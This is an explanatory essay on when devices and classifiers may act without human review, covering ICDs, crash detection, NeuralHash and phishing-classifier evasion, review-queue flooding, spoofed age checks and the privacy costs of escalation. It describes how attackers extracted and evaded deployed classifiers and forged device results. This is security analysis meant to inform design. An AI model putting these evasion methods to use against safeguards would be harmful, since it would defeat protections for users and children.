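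Waiting risks missing a lethal rhythm. The cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff accepted this risk in an editorial on the trial. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes him recommending "waiting for certainty of detection" even though ICDs would then systematically miss some important arrhythmias. Doctors have since described ten outpatients whose ICDs treated fibrillation late or not at all. Five died, and in nine of the ten the rhythm hadn't met the programmed criteria. Seven of those nine had settings that followed general recommendations, but no published trial had tested those settings on that manufacturer's devices. A delay that is safe on one device may therefore be unsafe on another.

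Abbott, another manufacturer, has added a second signal to catch such cases. Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals*, explain that an ICD normally relies on a signal from close to the wire's tip, which can be too weak during fibrillation. Abbott's software also uses a signal recorded across a wider area and can start treatment when the usual one fades.

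### A defibrillator with a button

The defibrillators on the walls of stations and offices leave more time, because a bystander has to fetch one and stick its pads to the patient's chest. Most are semi-automatic. The device analyses the heart's rhythm and, if a shock can treat it, charges and tells everyone to stand clear. A person then presses the button to deliver the shock.

That person usually can't read a heart trace, so pressing the button isn't a medical review. But the bystander can see whether someone is still touching the patient or the patient has started moving, which the device may not detect. The bystander also can't give a shock if the software finds no rhythm to treat. The bystander and the software are therefore two checks with different information, and either can stop the shock.

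Requiring a button press works because it takes only a moment and a person is already there to do it. An ICD that required one would be useless to someone who collapsed alone.

### Crash calls and scam warnings

Some phones and watches use motion and other sensors to detect a severe car crash. The device sounds an alarm and starts a countdown, and if the owner doesn't cancel, it calls the emergency services and gives them its location. The device has to treat silence as consent, because the people who most need an ambulance can't respond.

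After Apple introduced its version of crash detection in 2022, dispatchers near ski areas began receiving automatic calls from the devices of skiers who had fallen but weren't hurt. Users can cancel a call during the countdown, but a skier in a helmet and thick gloves may not notice a phone in a jacket pocket. Suppose the software wrongly detects 1,000 crashes among drivers and 1,000 among skiers. If 95% of the drivers cancel in time but only 40% of the skiers do, the drivers cause 50 false calls and the skiers 600. A designer therefore has to test whether people can cancel in the places where false alarms are common.

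A crash call still stays close to the principle, because the device calls a human for help. The dispatcher can listen, call back and decide what to send. A false call takes the dispatcher's time and reveals the owner's location, but it doesn't punish anyone.

Warnings about scam calls are milder still. Google offers them on some Pixel phones, where a model on the device checks calls for signs of fraud, such as a caller who claims to be from the bank and wants an urgent transfer. The phone alerts its owner, who may hang up or carry on. A scammer can empty an account within minutes, before a company could review the recording, but the owner can check by ringing the bank. If the phone ended the call by itself, a false alarm could cut off a real bank employee trying to stop a fraud.

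### What can replace a prior check

When nobody can review an action beforehand, the designer has to control the damage in other ways.

The most reliable safeguard is to restrict the device to a few actions. An emergency braking system that can only brake can't steer into the next lane, however badly it misreads the road. The action should also end quickly if the device was wrong. A car can release its brakes quickly, which limits the harm unless another vehicle has already hit it. An implanted defibrillator can't take back a shock, so it needs stronger evidence before it gives one.

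A short wait can provide that evidence, as MADIT-RIT found, or give someone time to cancel. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes doing both by letting ICD patients respond through a phone app before a shock. A patient who can answer is conscious, which suggests the heart is still pumping enough blood. Nobody has shown this would work in practice, and the ICD would still have to act if the patient didn't answer.

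A second sensor can reduce false alarms if both sensors have to agree, or reduce misses if either one can trigger the action. Abbott's second signal can start treatment by itself because it is meant to prevent missed fibrillation.

Testing before release can't find every rare fault. If the recalled Hyundais had travelled an average of 10,000 km each, their 376 reports would amount to one per 11 million km. Hyundai would then have needed about 34 million km of test driving to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such event before release. If only one incident in ten was reported, it would still have needed 3.4 million km, and one event might not have revealed the cause.

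Designers therefore also need a log of what the sensors detected and what the device did, so that engineers can find and correct faults. The 2024 rule, published on GovInfo, discusses data storage as an alternative to the tests for false activation, but the final standard kept the tests and doesn't require a log. It would be better to have both, since tests can keep a bad system off the road and a log can reveal the faults they missed, although neither helps the person injured by the first false activation.

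### Whether these cases refute the principle

An ICD can give someone a painful shock without anyone's agreement, and a car that brakes automatically can cause a crash, so both devices make consequential decisions. A rule that no device may ever make such decisions alone would ban ICDs, and people would die as a result.

One reply is that these devices control a physical process, such as a heartbeat in the case of an ICD, whereas a photo scanner is used to judge whether a person has done something wrong. This reply has some merit because a heart rate is fairly directly connected to the danger, while a photo like the ones Mark took for his son's doctor doesn't show why someone took it.

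But physical actions and judgements about people often overlap. If a car won't start because its camera system has classified the driver as drunk, the physical action rests on a judgement about a person, and a false alarm could leave them stranded at night. A physical action can also become the basis for a judgement later. In some countries, a patient may have to stop driving for months after a shock from an implanted defibrillator (ICD), and a car's braking log could be used as evidence against its driver.

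The time available separates the cases better. A parked car can request a breath test before refusing to start, so it doesn't need to rely on the camera alone. If the driver seems to fall asleep at 100 km/h, the car may have to sound an alarm and slow down at once, but it still has no reason to call the police without asking anyone.

The principle therefore needs an exception. A device may take a consequential action alone if the harm would occur before any useful check could finish and good evidence shows that acting does less harm than waiting. Even then, it should do only what can't wait. The cost-based rule for score thresholds supports this exception, since a review that arrives too late can't prevent the harm.

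Gun detection in schools is the hardest case, because in a real shooting people could die during a two-minute review. But at Kenwood High School there was time for a review, since reviewers had cancelled the false alert long before the first officer arrived. A school that wants a faster response could have the software lock the outside doors at once, as long as people inside can still get out, while a reviewer decides whether to send armed police.

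A company could also claim that its scanner must report people immediately because a child may be in danger. A few minutes of review will rarely matter for a stored photo, but they might for a live video of abuse, although the police still need time to find the address and get there. The company should put such cases at the front of the queue and have reviewers on duty at night, which is a better way to save a few minutes than letting the software accuse people by itself.

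## What an attacker who holds the model can still do

An attacker who has copied the model from a phone and knows every threshold might try to frame an innocent person, get their own material past the scan, or flood the reviewers with false alarms. Limiting the classifier to filtering and escalation makes framing much harder but doesn't help against evasion. It also makes flooding possible, because escalation creates a review queue that a classifier acting alone wouldn't have.

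### Framing someone

On 18 August 2021, before Apple had launched its photo scan, a programmer using the name AsuharietYgvar published what they said was a working copy of NeuralHash. Hours later someone else announced a collision (two different pictures with the same hash), according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) notes that the code was already in iOS 14.3. Apple replied that the final version would be different. It also pointed to the secret second hash on its servers and to manual review, 9to5Mac reported.

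Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* explains that a forger who wants to frame someone needs the hash of a picture in the database, not just a collision between two arbitrary pictures. Apple's blinding hid those hashes, but anyone who had a known abuse image and the algorithm could compute that image's hash.

If matches had triggered reports automatically, a forger who got 31 such pictures into someone's iCloud library could have had that person reported to NCMEC. Under Apple's plan, the same pictures would only have started a review. The victim would also have lost little privacy, because the server could have opened only the matching pictures, which came from the forger.

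The review helps only if it uses evidence the forger can't control. Apple's second hash had to stay secret and make different mistakes from NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork speculated that the two might be built alike and called for Apple to publish how often both erred on the same image. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, ran the colliding pictures through CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to words, and CLIP easily told them apart. But the pictures weren't designed to fool CLIP, so the test is weak evidence of how well CLIP would do against a forger who tries to fool both it and NeuralHash.

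The forger chooses what the human reviewer sees, so if the forger starts with a harmless picture that people also tend to misjudge, the reviewer may confirm the match. Apple's reviewers couldn't have compared the forgery with the database picture it supposedly copied. Someone at NCMEC could, and would spot the forgery at once, because the forger can't alter the original. When a classifier looks for new images, there is no original to compare, so the reviewer would need other evidence, such as server records of who sent the picture and whether the recipient ever opened it.

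Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed. They found several collisions between different human faces after about 65,000 hash computations, without using any knowledge of how the hash works. In theory, that should take about 280 trillion computations.

This result is less worrying for framing than for accidental errors. A forger has to match a particular database entry, whereas here a collision between any two of the 65,000 faces counted, and those faces form about 2 billion pairs. Accidental errors are a greater concern because family albums are full of faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found near-matches in PhotoDNA after roughly 25,000 to 130,000 computations, which is some reason to doubt that the estimate of one false positive in 50 billion holds for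 portraits.

### Getting past the first check

Reviewers never see a picture that the phone lets through, so the phone's recall limits the recall of the whole system. Suppose a phone model catches 90% of ordinary forbidden pictures, but 30% of all forbidden pictures come from people with a tool that always evades it. The phone then escalates 63% of the forbidden pictures (0.7 × 0.9), and even a perfect server and reviewers can't find the rest. The company might not notice, because the share of flags that reviewers confirm could stay about the same.

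Chrome's phishing classifier is the best-documented example. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues extracted the model from Chromium. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted rules and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Pages scoring 0.5 or more counted as phishing.

Google had tried to hide the 1,009 features used in its rules, such as words on the page, by storing only their cryptographic hashes. These hashes can't be reversed directly, but anyone can hash many likely words and see which ones match. Liang and colleagues recovered 81% of the features this way within about 12 hours, which fully revealed 1,807 of the 2,130 rules. They then took 100 real phishing pages and got all of them past the classifier by adding features that lowered the score or removing ones that raised it. One page's score fell from 0.9986 to 0.4591 after four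 changes to its wording.

Liang and colleagues suggested deep neural networks as a defence, because the internal features of such networks are hard for people to interpret. Google later added a neural network that examines a picture of the page. In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues, again including Liang, tested it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. They slightly altered 135 phishing pages that the network had detected, and all 135 then got past it. The alterations took about 11 minutes per page without a graphics processor. The 2016 method also still worked on the older classifier.

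The altered pages remained convincing. When 23 computer science students looked at pages for five seconds each, they correctly located the changes on 34% of the altered pages and reported changes on 33% of the unaltered ones.

Liang and colleagues write that Chrome blocked a page when the local score reached the threshold, but Miao and colleagues write that the older classifier reported the page to Google, which had to confirm it before Chrome blocked it. This difference matters a great deal to the owner of a wrongly flagged website, but not to a phisher whose page scores 0.46, because that score is below the threshold and Chrome displays the page in both accounts.

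Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* that earlier attacks were less practical because they damaged a page's appearance or functions and assumed full access to the model. The student test weakens the objection about appearance, and full access is a realistic assumption for a model that Google sends to every user.

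Miao and colleagues found that simple defences helped. After they retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it detected all of the other 85. Filtering out visual noise let the original network detect 92 of the 135. But they had made those pages to fool the unprotected network, and a phisher could extract the improved one and make new pages to fool it. Frequent updates would at least force phishers to keep repeating that work.

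Keeping a model secret might help against evasion, but a model on a phone can't reliably be kept secret. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that the hashes NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ resisted evasion well when the attacker could only submit pictures and observe the results. Hiding NeuralHash would also have undercut Apple's promise that outside researchers could check the software, as Educated Guesswork points out.

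A better approach is to escalate whenever a page does something the attack needs, as Chrome does with keyboard locks. A scammer can then avoid the trigger only by giving up the lock. This doesn't work for a stored photograph, because it takes no action that could trigger escalation.

### Flooding the reviewers

Someone who can forge one match can forge thousands and send them all to review. According to Educated Guesswork, human review would probably prevent most false police reports but would cope badly with a huge number of cases.

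Suppose a team can check 10,000 items a day and normally receives 8,000. If attackers add 12,000 forged items a day, the backlog grows by 10,000 items a day, even if reviewers recognize every forgery. After five days, 50,000 items are waiting, and a new report of a child in danger takes five days to reach a reviewer.

Reviewing the highest scores first makes the attack worse, because an attacker who has the model can tune forged items until they score higher than the real ones. With 12,000 forged items a day at the front of the queue and time to review only 10,000, the reviewers never reach a real case.

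A secret server model works better as a filter before human review because attackers can't test their forgeries on it privately. If it rejected 99% of the forged items, only 120 a day would reach the team. It would also reject some real cases, so the company would have to accept slightly lower recall.

The company could also limit how many items each account can send to review. With a limit of 20 a day, attackers would need 600 accounts to send 12,000 items in a day. But if the system ignores everything after the 20th item, an offender can send 20 forged pictures in the morning and real ones in the afternoon, so the extra items should go into a slower queue. The limit should also apply to the sender, because otherwise an abuser could use up a child's daily limit with harmless pictures before sending an illegal one.

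Another option is to cap the time reviewers spend on each account, for example by checking five random items and setting the rest aside if all five are harmless. An offender could exploit this by hiding 10 illegal pictures among 490 forged ones. Five random checks would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the illegal ones. Reviewers would have to check about 130 of the 500 pictures to have a 95% chance.

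Distrusting accounts with many false alarms has the same weakness, since an offender can trigger false alarms on purpose.

### Random audits of unflagged items

The only direct way to find what the phone misses is to check some of the items it didn't flag. If the company audits each item with probability *a*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* bad items is:

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

At an audit rate of 1%, each bad item has a 99% chance of escaping the audit. The chance that 300 bad items all escape is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the audit has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. At a rate of 0.1%, the audit has the same chance only if there are about 3,000 bad items. A person with ten bad items has a 90% chance of escaping the 1% audit.

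Auditing private pictures takes far more work and invades far more privacy than randomly checking card payments. At Microsoft's volume of 9.6 billion items a year, a 1% audit would select 96 million, nearly all of them innocent. Looking at each for 30 seconds would take 800,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 400 people. If the scan had missed 2,600 illegal items, the audit would find about 26 of them. Strangers would look at about 3.7 million messages or pictures from innocent people for each illegal item they found.

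The company could use those 26 finds to measure recall, estimating that the scan had missed between 1,700 and 3,800 items. It couldn't learn this from its flagged items. But it could hardly justify reading 96 million private items to get that estimate, and Apple's encryption would have prevented such an audit.

Audits make more sense for public web pages or for pictures that volunteers have agreed to share. The server also has to choose which items to audit, because an offender who controls the phone could change any random selection made on it.

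### Trusting a phone's all-clear

If a server accepts a device's "nothing found" report without checking it, the attacker can send that report directly instead of having to fool the classifier.

Age checks have exposed this weakness. According to EFF (2026), Discord, a chat service, requires companies that estimate users' ages from their faces to do so entirely on the user's device. This protects privacy because the face scan never has to leave the device. Biometric Update's *Discord age assurance vendor trial raises questions about transparency* reports that k-ID, one of Discord's suppliers, states in its privacy policy that it receives only the result of a check, not the evidence.

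In early 2026, independent researchers examined k-ID's system, which Discord and Twitch used. IlSoftware.it's *Discord e Twitch, verifica età aggirata con metadati falsi* explains that the user's device calculated numbers from the face scan and sent those to the server instead of the picture. The researchers could make up numbers that the server accepted as a real scan. A more accurate age classifier wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't need to run the classifier.

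The server could not verify that a genuine device had produced the numbers. With hardware attestation, a protected chip could sign the result to confirm that it came from the unmodified app. This would make invented results much harder to send, but the genuine app might still scan a fake face. Sims's *This browser-based tool can fool facial age checks using 3D avatars* describes a free tool that shows the scanner an animated character that can turn its head and open its mouth. The tool's creator says it works, according to 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check*. k-ID said it was monitoring attempts to get around its checks.

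It isn't clear how many children get past age checks in these ways. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* suggests that reports of defeated checks may be greatly exaggerated. Researchers quoted in Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE* caution that other signals might correct a wrong visual estimate, though they hadn't tested this.

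In September 2026, Discord launched a system that relies partly on information about each account, and it says 90% of users won't need an active check (McConvey (2026), in *Discord launches age-adaptive design, says 90% of users won't need active checks*). k-ID handles checks for the rest. That group probably includes many teenagers whose accounts make them look young, and they have the most reason to fake a result. If a device reports that such a user is an adult, the server should require a second kind of evidence before lifting the restrictions, even though this will annoy some real adults.

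## What each design costs in privacy, delay and offline use

A classifier on a phone can check every photo without showing any of them to the company. Escalation gives up some of that privacy by sending the company the photos people would least like a stranger to see. If a nudity filter checks 10,000 photos and sends three to a server, those three are more likely to show a child in the bath than a meal. Escalation reveals far fewer photos than a scan on the company's servers, which would receive all 10,000, but the photos it sends have already been picked out as likely to be sensitive.

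### What an escalation discloses

An escalation can reveal four things:

- the content, such as the photo itself
- a derived signal, such as a score, a hash or a small copy
- the fact that the device escalated something
- the number of times it has done so

A designer can reduce the loss of privacy by sending a low-resolution copy, but that copy may still identify the owner while hiding the detail that would clear them. Shrinking a photo from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 200 by 150 leaves one pixel in 400. A rash 100 pixels wide becomes a smudge five pixels wide, so a reviewer would be even less likely to understand why Mark photographed his son. Faces can survive much greater shrinking. Abelson and colleagues cite work by Neal Krawetz, who showed how to turn PhotoDNA hashes back into grey thumbnails of 26 by 26 pixels, in which some faces are recognisable.

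Apple's NeuralHash produces shorter hashes, which Abelson and colleagues consider much less vulnerable to this. But any server that receives a readable hash can compare it with any list. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) suggests splitting the hash between several servers so that none can read it alone. The servers then have to exchange more messages, which adds delay.

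A reviewer who receives only a hash or a score also can't correct a mistake. Levy and Robinson, who were technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency GCHQ, similarly write that a tip containing account data but no content almost certainly wouldn't justify police surveillance or an arrest. That protects people from weak accusations, but a company seeking police action usually has to show somebody the content.

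The user can agree to the disclosure instead. Levy and Robinson propose a report button that tells the user a moderator will read the last few messages, then uploads them. The other person in the conversation hasn't agreed to this. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) discusses letting people redact parts of a report, and using encryption keys that expire so that nobody can read it later. Both options can deprive the reviewer of evidence. Someone might redact the message in which they made a threat, and if the keys expire after 30 days, a reviewer handling an appeal on day 45 can't read the report.

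A private server check lets a phone look something up without showing the server what it is looking for. In *Private Set Membership*, Google encrypts its list with a secret key, and the phone encrypts its query with another key before sending it. If only the phone learns the answer, reviewers never hear about the case, so this method suits warnings better than investigations. The check also needs an internet connection.

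A hash list stored on the phone works offline, but *Outside Looking In* (2022) warns that a malicious user may be able to discover the hashes. Levy and Robinson mention giving each phone only a random part of the list, mainly to save storage. If each phone held 10% of the list, a person with one listed image would have a 90% chance of escaping detection, and a person with 30 would have about a 4% chance.

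Hiding whether and how often a phone escalates usually adds delay or uses more data. Suppose each phone sends one record every night, using a dummy when it has nothing to escalate. Someone watching the network would see the same traffic from every phone. But five flagged photos would take five nights to arrive, which could be far too slow if a child is in danger. The server would also recognise a dummy on opening it, unless the records stayed unreadable until an account reached a threshold number of matches, as in Apple's plan. Bhowmick and colleagues suggested that the server process possible matches about once a week, so even an account well past the threshold might wait several days for review.

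### Whether the limits would last

Abelson and colleagues argue that scanning a message before the app encrypts it makes end-to-end encryption moot. They also argue that a match threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the company can change both the threshold and the list of targets.

Once every phone can compare its owner's files with a list, searching for something else requires only a new list. The company could just as easily lower the threshold from 30 matches to one. Outsiders would struggle to notice a new target, because a list of abuse images has to stay secret. Searching people would also become very cheap. The average US wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, and Abelson and colleagues regard such costs as a protection against government intrusion.

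They give examples of governments using this kind of power. In 2009, China mandated Green Dam for new PCs. The program was advertised as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Neither concession involved scanning phones, but both are good evidence that a company's promise to refuse may not hold. Ross Anderson, one of Abelson's co-authors, predicted that a scanner would next look for missing children, then photos of the Dalai Lama, then whatever copyright lawyers wanted.

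An attacker could also add a target without the company's help. Abelson and colleagues describe altering a real abuse image until its hash matches that of another picture, such as a protest photo. A child-protection group might then add the altered image to its list, and anyone checking the group's pictures would see only abuse. Under Apple's plan, reviewers would probably have rejected the resulting matches, but they would have seen the protest photos first, and a government could have ordered Apple to name the owners.

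Phone makers can already install any software they like through updates, so a government that could force Apple to change a list could also force it to build a scanner. But a company has a better excuse for refusing when the scanner doesn't exist. Educated Guesswork argues that Apple could fairly easily have extended its scan to photos outside iCloud because it had "already done the hard part."

### Can the public check the list?

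Levy and Robinson reply that child-protection groups could agree on one list and use a Merkle tree to show that nobody has tampered with it. The publisher hashes every entry, combines the results in pairs and hashes those, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, so phones that show the same root have the same list. Proving that an entry belongs to a list of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

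That doesn't establish what the pictures show. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed three further checks:

1. Outside groups can certify that they approve the list. This would expose a company that added its own targets, but not groups that had agreed to add them.
2. The company can prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list. A newspaper could ask about a famous protest photo, but nobody can ask about a picture they haven't thought of.
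3. Users eventually learn about false matches. This would help to reveal misuse, though only after someone may have seen the pictures.

Educated Guesswork describes ways around a verified list. A company could put every country's targets on one worldwide list and use its servers to select which matches to pursue in each country. The phone also calculates the root it displays, so a compromised phone could show the right value while using a different list. Researchers can inspect the software Apple distributes, but they can't tell from it what a particular person's phone is running.

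Verification therefore makes a secret change much harder but doesn't prevent an open one. Publicity might be enough to stop a government from adding political targets in a country with free courts and newspapers, but elsewhere the government could pass a law requiring them. Scheffler and colleagues themselves say that technology alone can't fully resolve the question of trust.

Some of the people who know these systems best remain unconvinced by them. Kulshrestha and Mayer explored private matching for encrypted services in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* at about the same time as Apple. Both they and eventually Apple, which cancelled its plan, were reluctant about such systems, according to *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023). Scheffler and Mayer don't believe that systems that disclose encrypted content are trustworthy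 enough to deploy. In the 2024 version of their paper, Abelson and colleagues still found "no design space" that would substantially help the police without seriously endangering law-abiding people's privacy and security.

Scanning may also affect people whose photos never match anything. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposal for a regulation laying down rules* (2023) predicted that innocent adults would change their behaviour under the Commission's 2022 proposal to avoid false accusations. The prediction was based on interviews and existing research, so the size of the effect is unknown. A parent who stopped sending photos to a doctor, for example, would lose a way of getting medical advice even if the scanner never made a mistake.

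The case against scanning that reveals content to a company or the police is strong, and public verification only partly answers it. But Abelson and colleagues overstate it by writing that their analysis holds whoever receives the alert, including the user. If a warning stays on the phone, a false match exposes no photo to a stranger, and a forged match can't get anybody reported. A nudity classifier also doesn't need a secret list of known images. The company could still change the software later, but a warning shown only to the user does far less harm than a report to the company or the police.

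### What a warning can and can't do

Scheffler and Mayer use the term "full client privacy" for systems that give the result only to the user's device. One example is a spam filter that runs on the recipient's phone and moves a message to another folder. It works offline, and the recipient can correct a mistake by opening the folder.

Showing a warning doesn't guarantee privacy, because the classifier may not run on the user's device. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a browser extension that can cover upsetting posts with a warning the user can click through. The extension sends the text and image URLs of public posts to a server for analysis, without the user's identity. This is reasonable for public posts, but it would expose private messages.

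A warning doesn't stop a user who wants the content. Two offenders exchanging abuse images would both tap "continue". Levy and Robinson therefore distinguish image sharing between offenders from grooming, where one person probably wants protection. For grooming, they propose a language model on the phone that warns only the potential victim and suggests reporting the conversation. An offender may install a modified app without the detector, but a child is unlikely to.

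Even then, many children won't report because of shame, coercion or distrust of the authorities, as Levy and Robinson acknowledge. They also acknowledge that unreliable warnings would teach children to ignore all warnings. If one conversation in 10,000 involves grooming and the model wrongly flags 1% of the others, children would see about 100 false warnings for every real one, even if the model caught every case of grooming.

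For cases such as a highly reliable match or imminent danger, Levy and Robinson would consider letting the app send content to moderators without asking the user. This might save a child who can't ask for help. It would also turn the warning into a scanner that discloses private messages, with all the problems that Abelson and colleagues describe.

### Five designs compared

The table assumes the classifier runs on the device and attackers can extract it. For payment terminals, which use fixed rules, the last column covers an attacker who knows the rules and limits.

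| Design | What leaves the device | Added delay | Behaviour offline | Cost of a false positive | What leaked weights buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only | Nothing | A moment to read the warning | Works normally | A needless interruption | Pictures that avoid the warning or trigger it |
| Match threshold | A locked record of every item; matching content once past the threshold | None for the user; possibly days before review | Records wait for a connection | Little from one match; strangers see the content after enough of them | Altered copies that don't match, or harmless pictures that do |
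| Score-based server review | Every flagged item, or data about it | Usually under a second for a server; minutes to days for a person | Holds, allows or queues the item | Lost privacy and a wait | A way past the first check, or a flood of false cases |
| Capped offline authority with later audit | A record of each action, sent later | None below the cap | Works until it reaches the cap | A refused or postponed action | Misuse up to the cap, possibly on many cards or accounts |
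| Immediate local action | Nothing, unless the device sends its log | None | Works normally | From an unwanted blur to a crash or shock | Inputs that cause or prevent the action |

A designer can combine these. For example, a car can brake immediately and send its log for review later, and a phone can warn its owner and offer a report button.

### Choosing for a messaging app

Suppose an encrypted messaging app has 20 million users who each receive ten pictures a day, and its makers want to protect people from unwanted nude pictures. Their classifier wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000.

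With server review, phones would send about 200,000 harmless private pictures to the company every day. Checking each for 30 seconds would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. If the phone only blurred the picture and showed a warning, each user would have to tap past a needless warning about once every 100 days. The warning is the better choice, with a report button for people who want help.

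A cap on how many strangers a new account can contact would be a good addition, since it requires no access to content. A match threshold ranks next, and server review of every flag ranks last. The threshold would expose fewer innocent pictures than server review, but it would miss a picture that someone had just taken of themselves, and the company would have to put a secret list on every phone. The chosen design would do almost nothing about two adults who willingly exchange abuse images, and the company should say so openly.

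If the same company runs a public forum, server review would move from last place to first. Anyone can already see the posts, so users lose little privacy when a flagged one is sent to a reviewer. The reviewer could also remove illegal pictures, which a warning would leave online.

### Choosing for a rural payment terminal

If a village shop handles 200 purchases averaging €20 over a 12-hour day and loses its connection for three hours, about 50 customers will try to pay offline. Their purchases will total about €1,000.

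If the terminal needs the bank's approval for every purchase, it refuses all 50. With a 20% profit margin, the shop loses about €200 a day in profit, and some customers go home without food. If the terminal can approve small purchases offline, and one in 500 is bad at an average loss of €40, the expected loss is about €4 a day. About one offline purchase in ten would have to be bad before the two costs were equal. The bank may bear the fraud losses while the shop keeps the profit, so they need to agree on the cap and on who pays.

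Capped offline authority is therefore the best design for this shop. A warning to the cashier adds little, because the cashier can't tell whether the customer's account is empty. Waiting for several suspicious purchases would let a thief make the first few. The terminal could also keep a list of stolen cards and refuse them immediately, though it would miss any card reported stolen since the last update. The later audit reduces the customer's privacy only slightly, because the bank receives a record of the purchase anyway.

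A city shop with the same sales but only three minutes offline a day would lose about €3 in profit by refusing every offline purchase. The bank could reasonably require its approval for every sale there, since the shop would lose little and thieves would have no offline limit to exploit.
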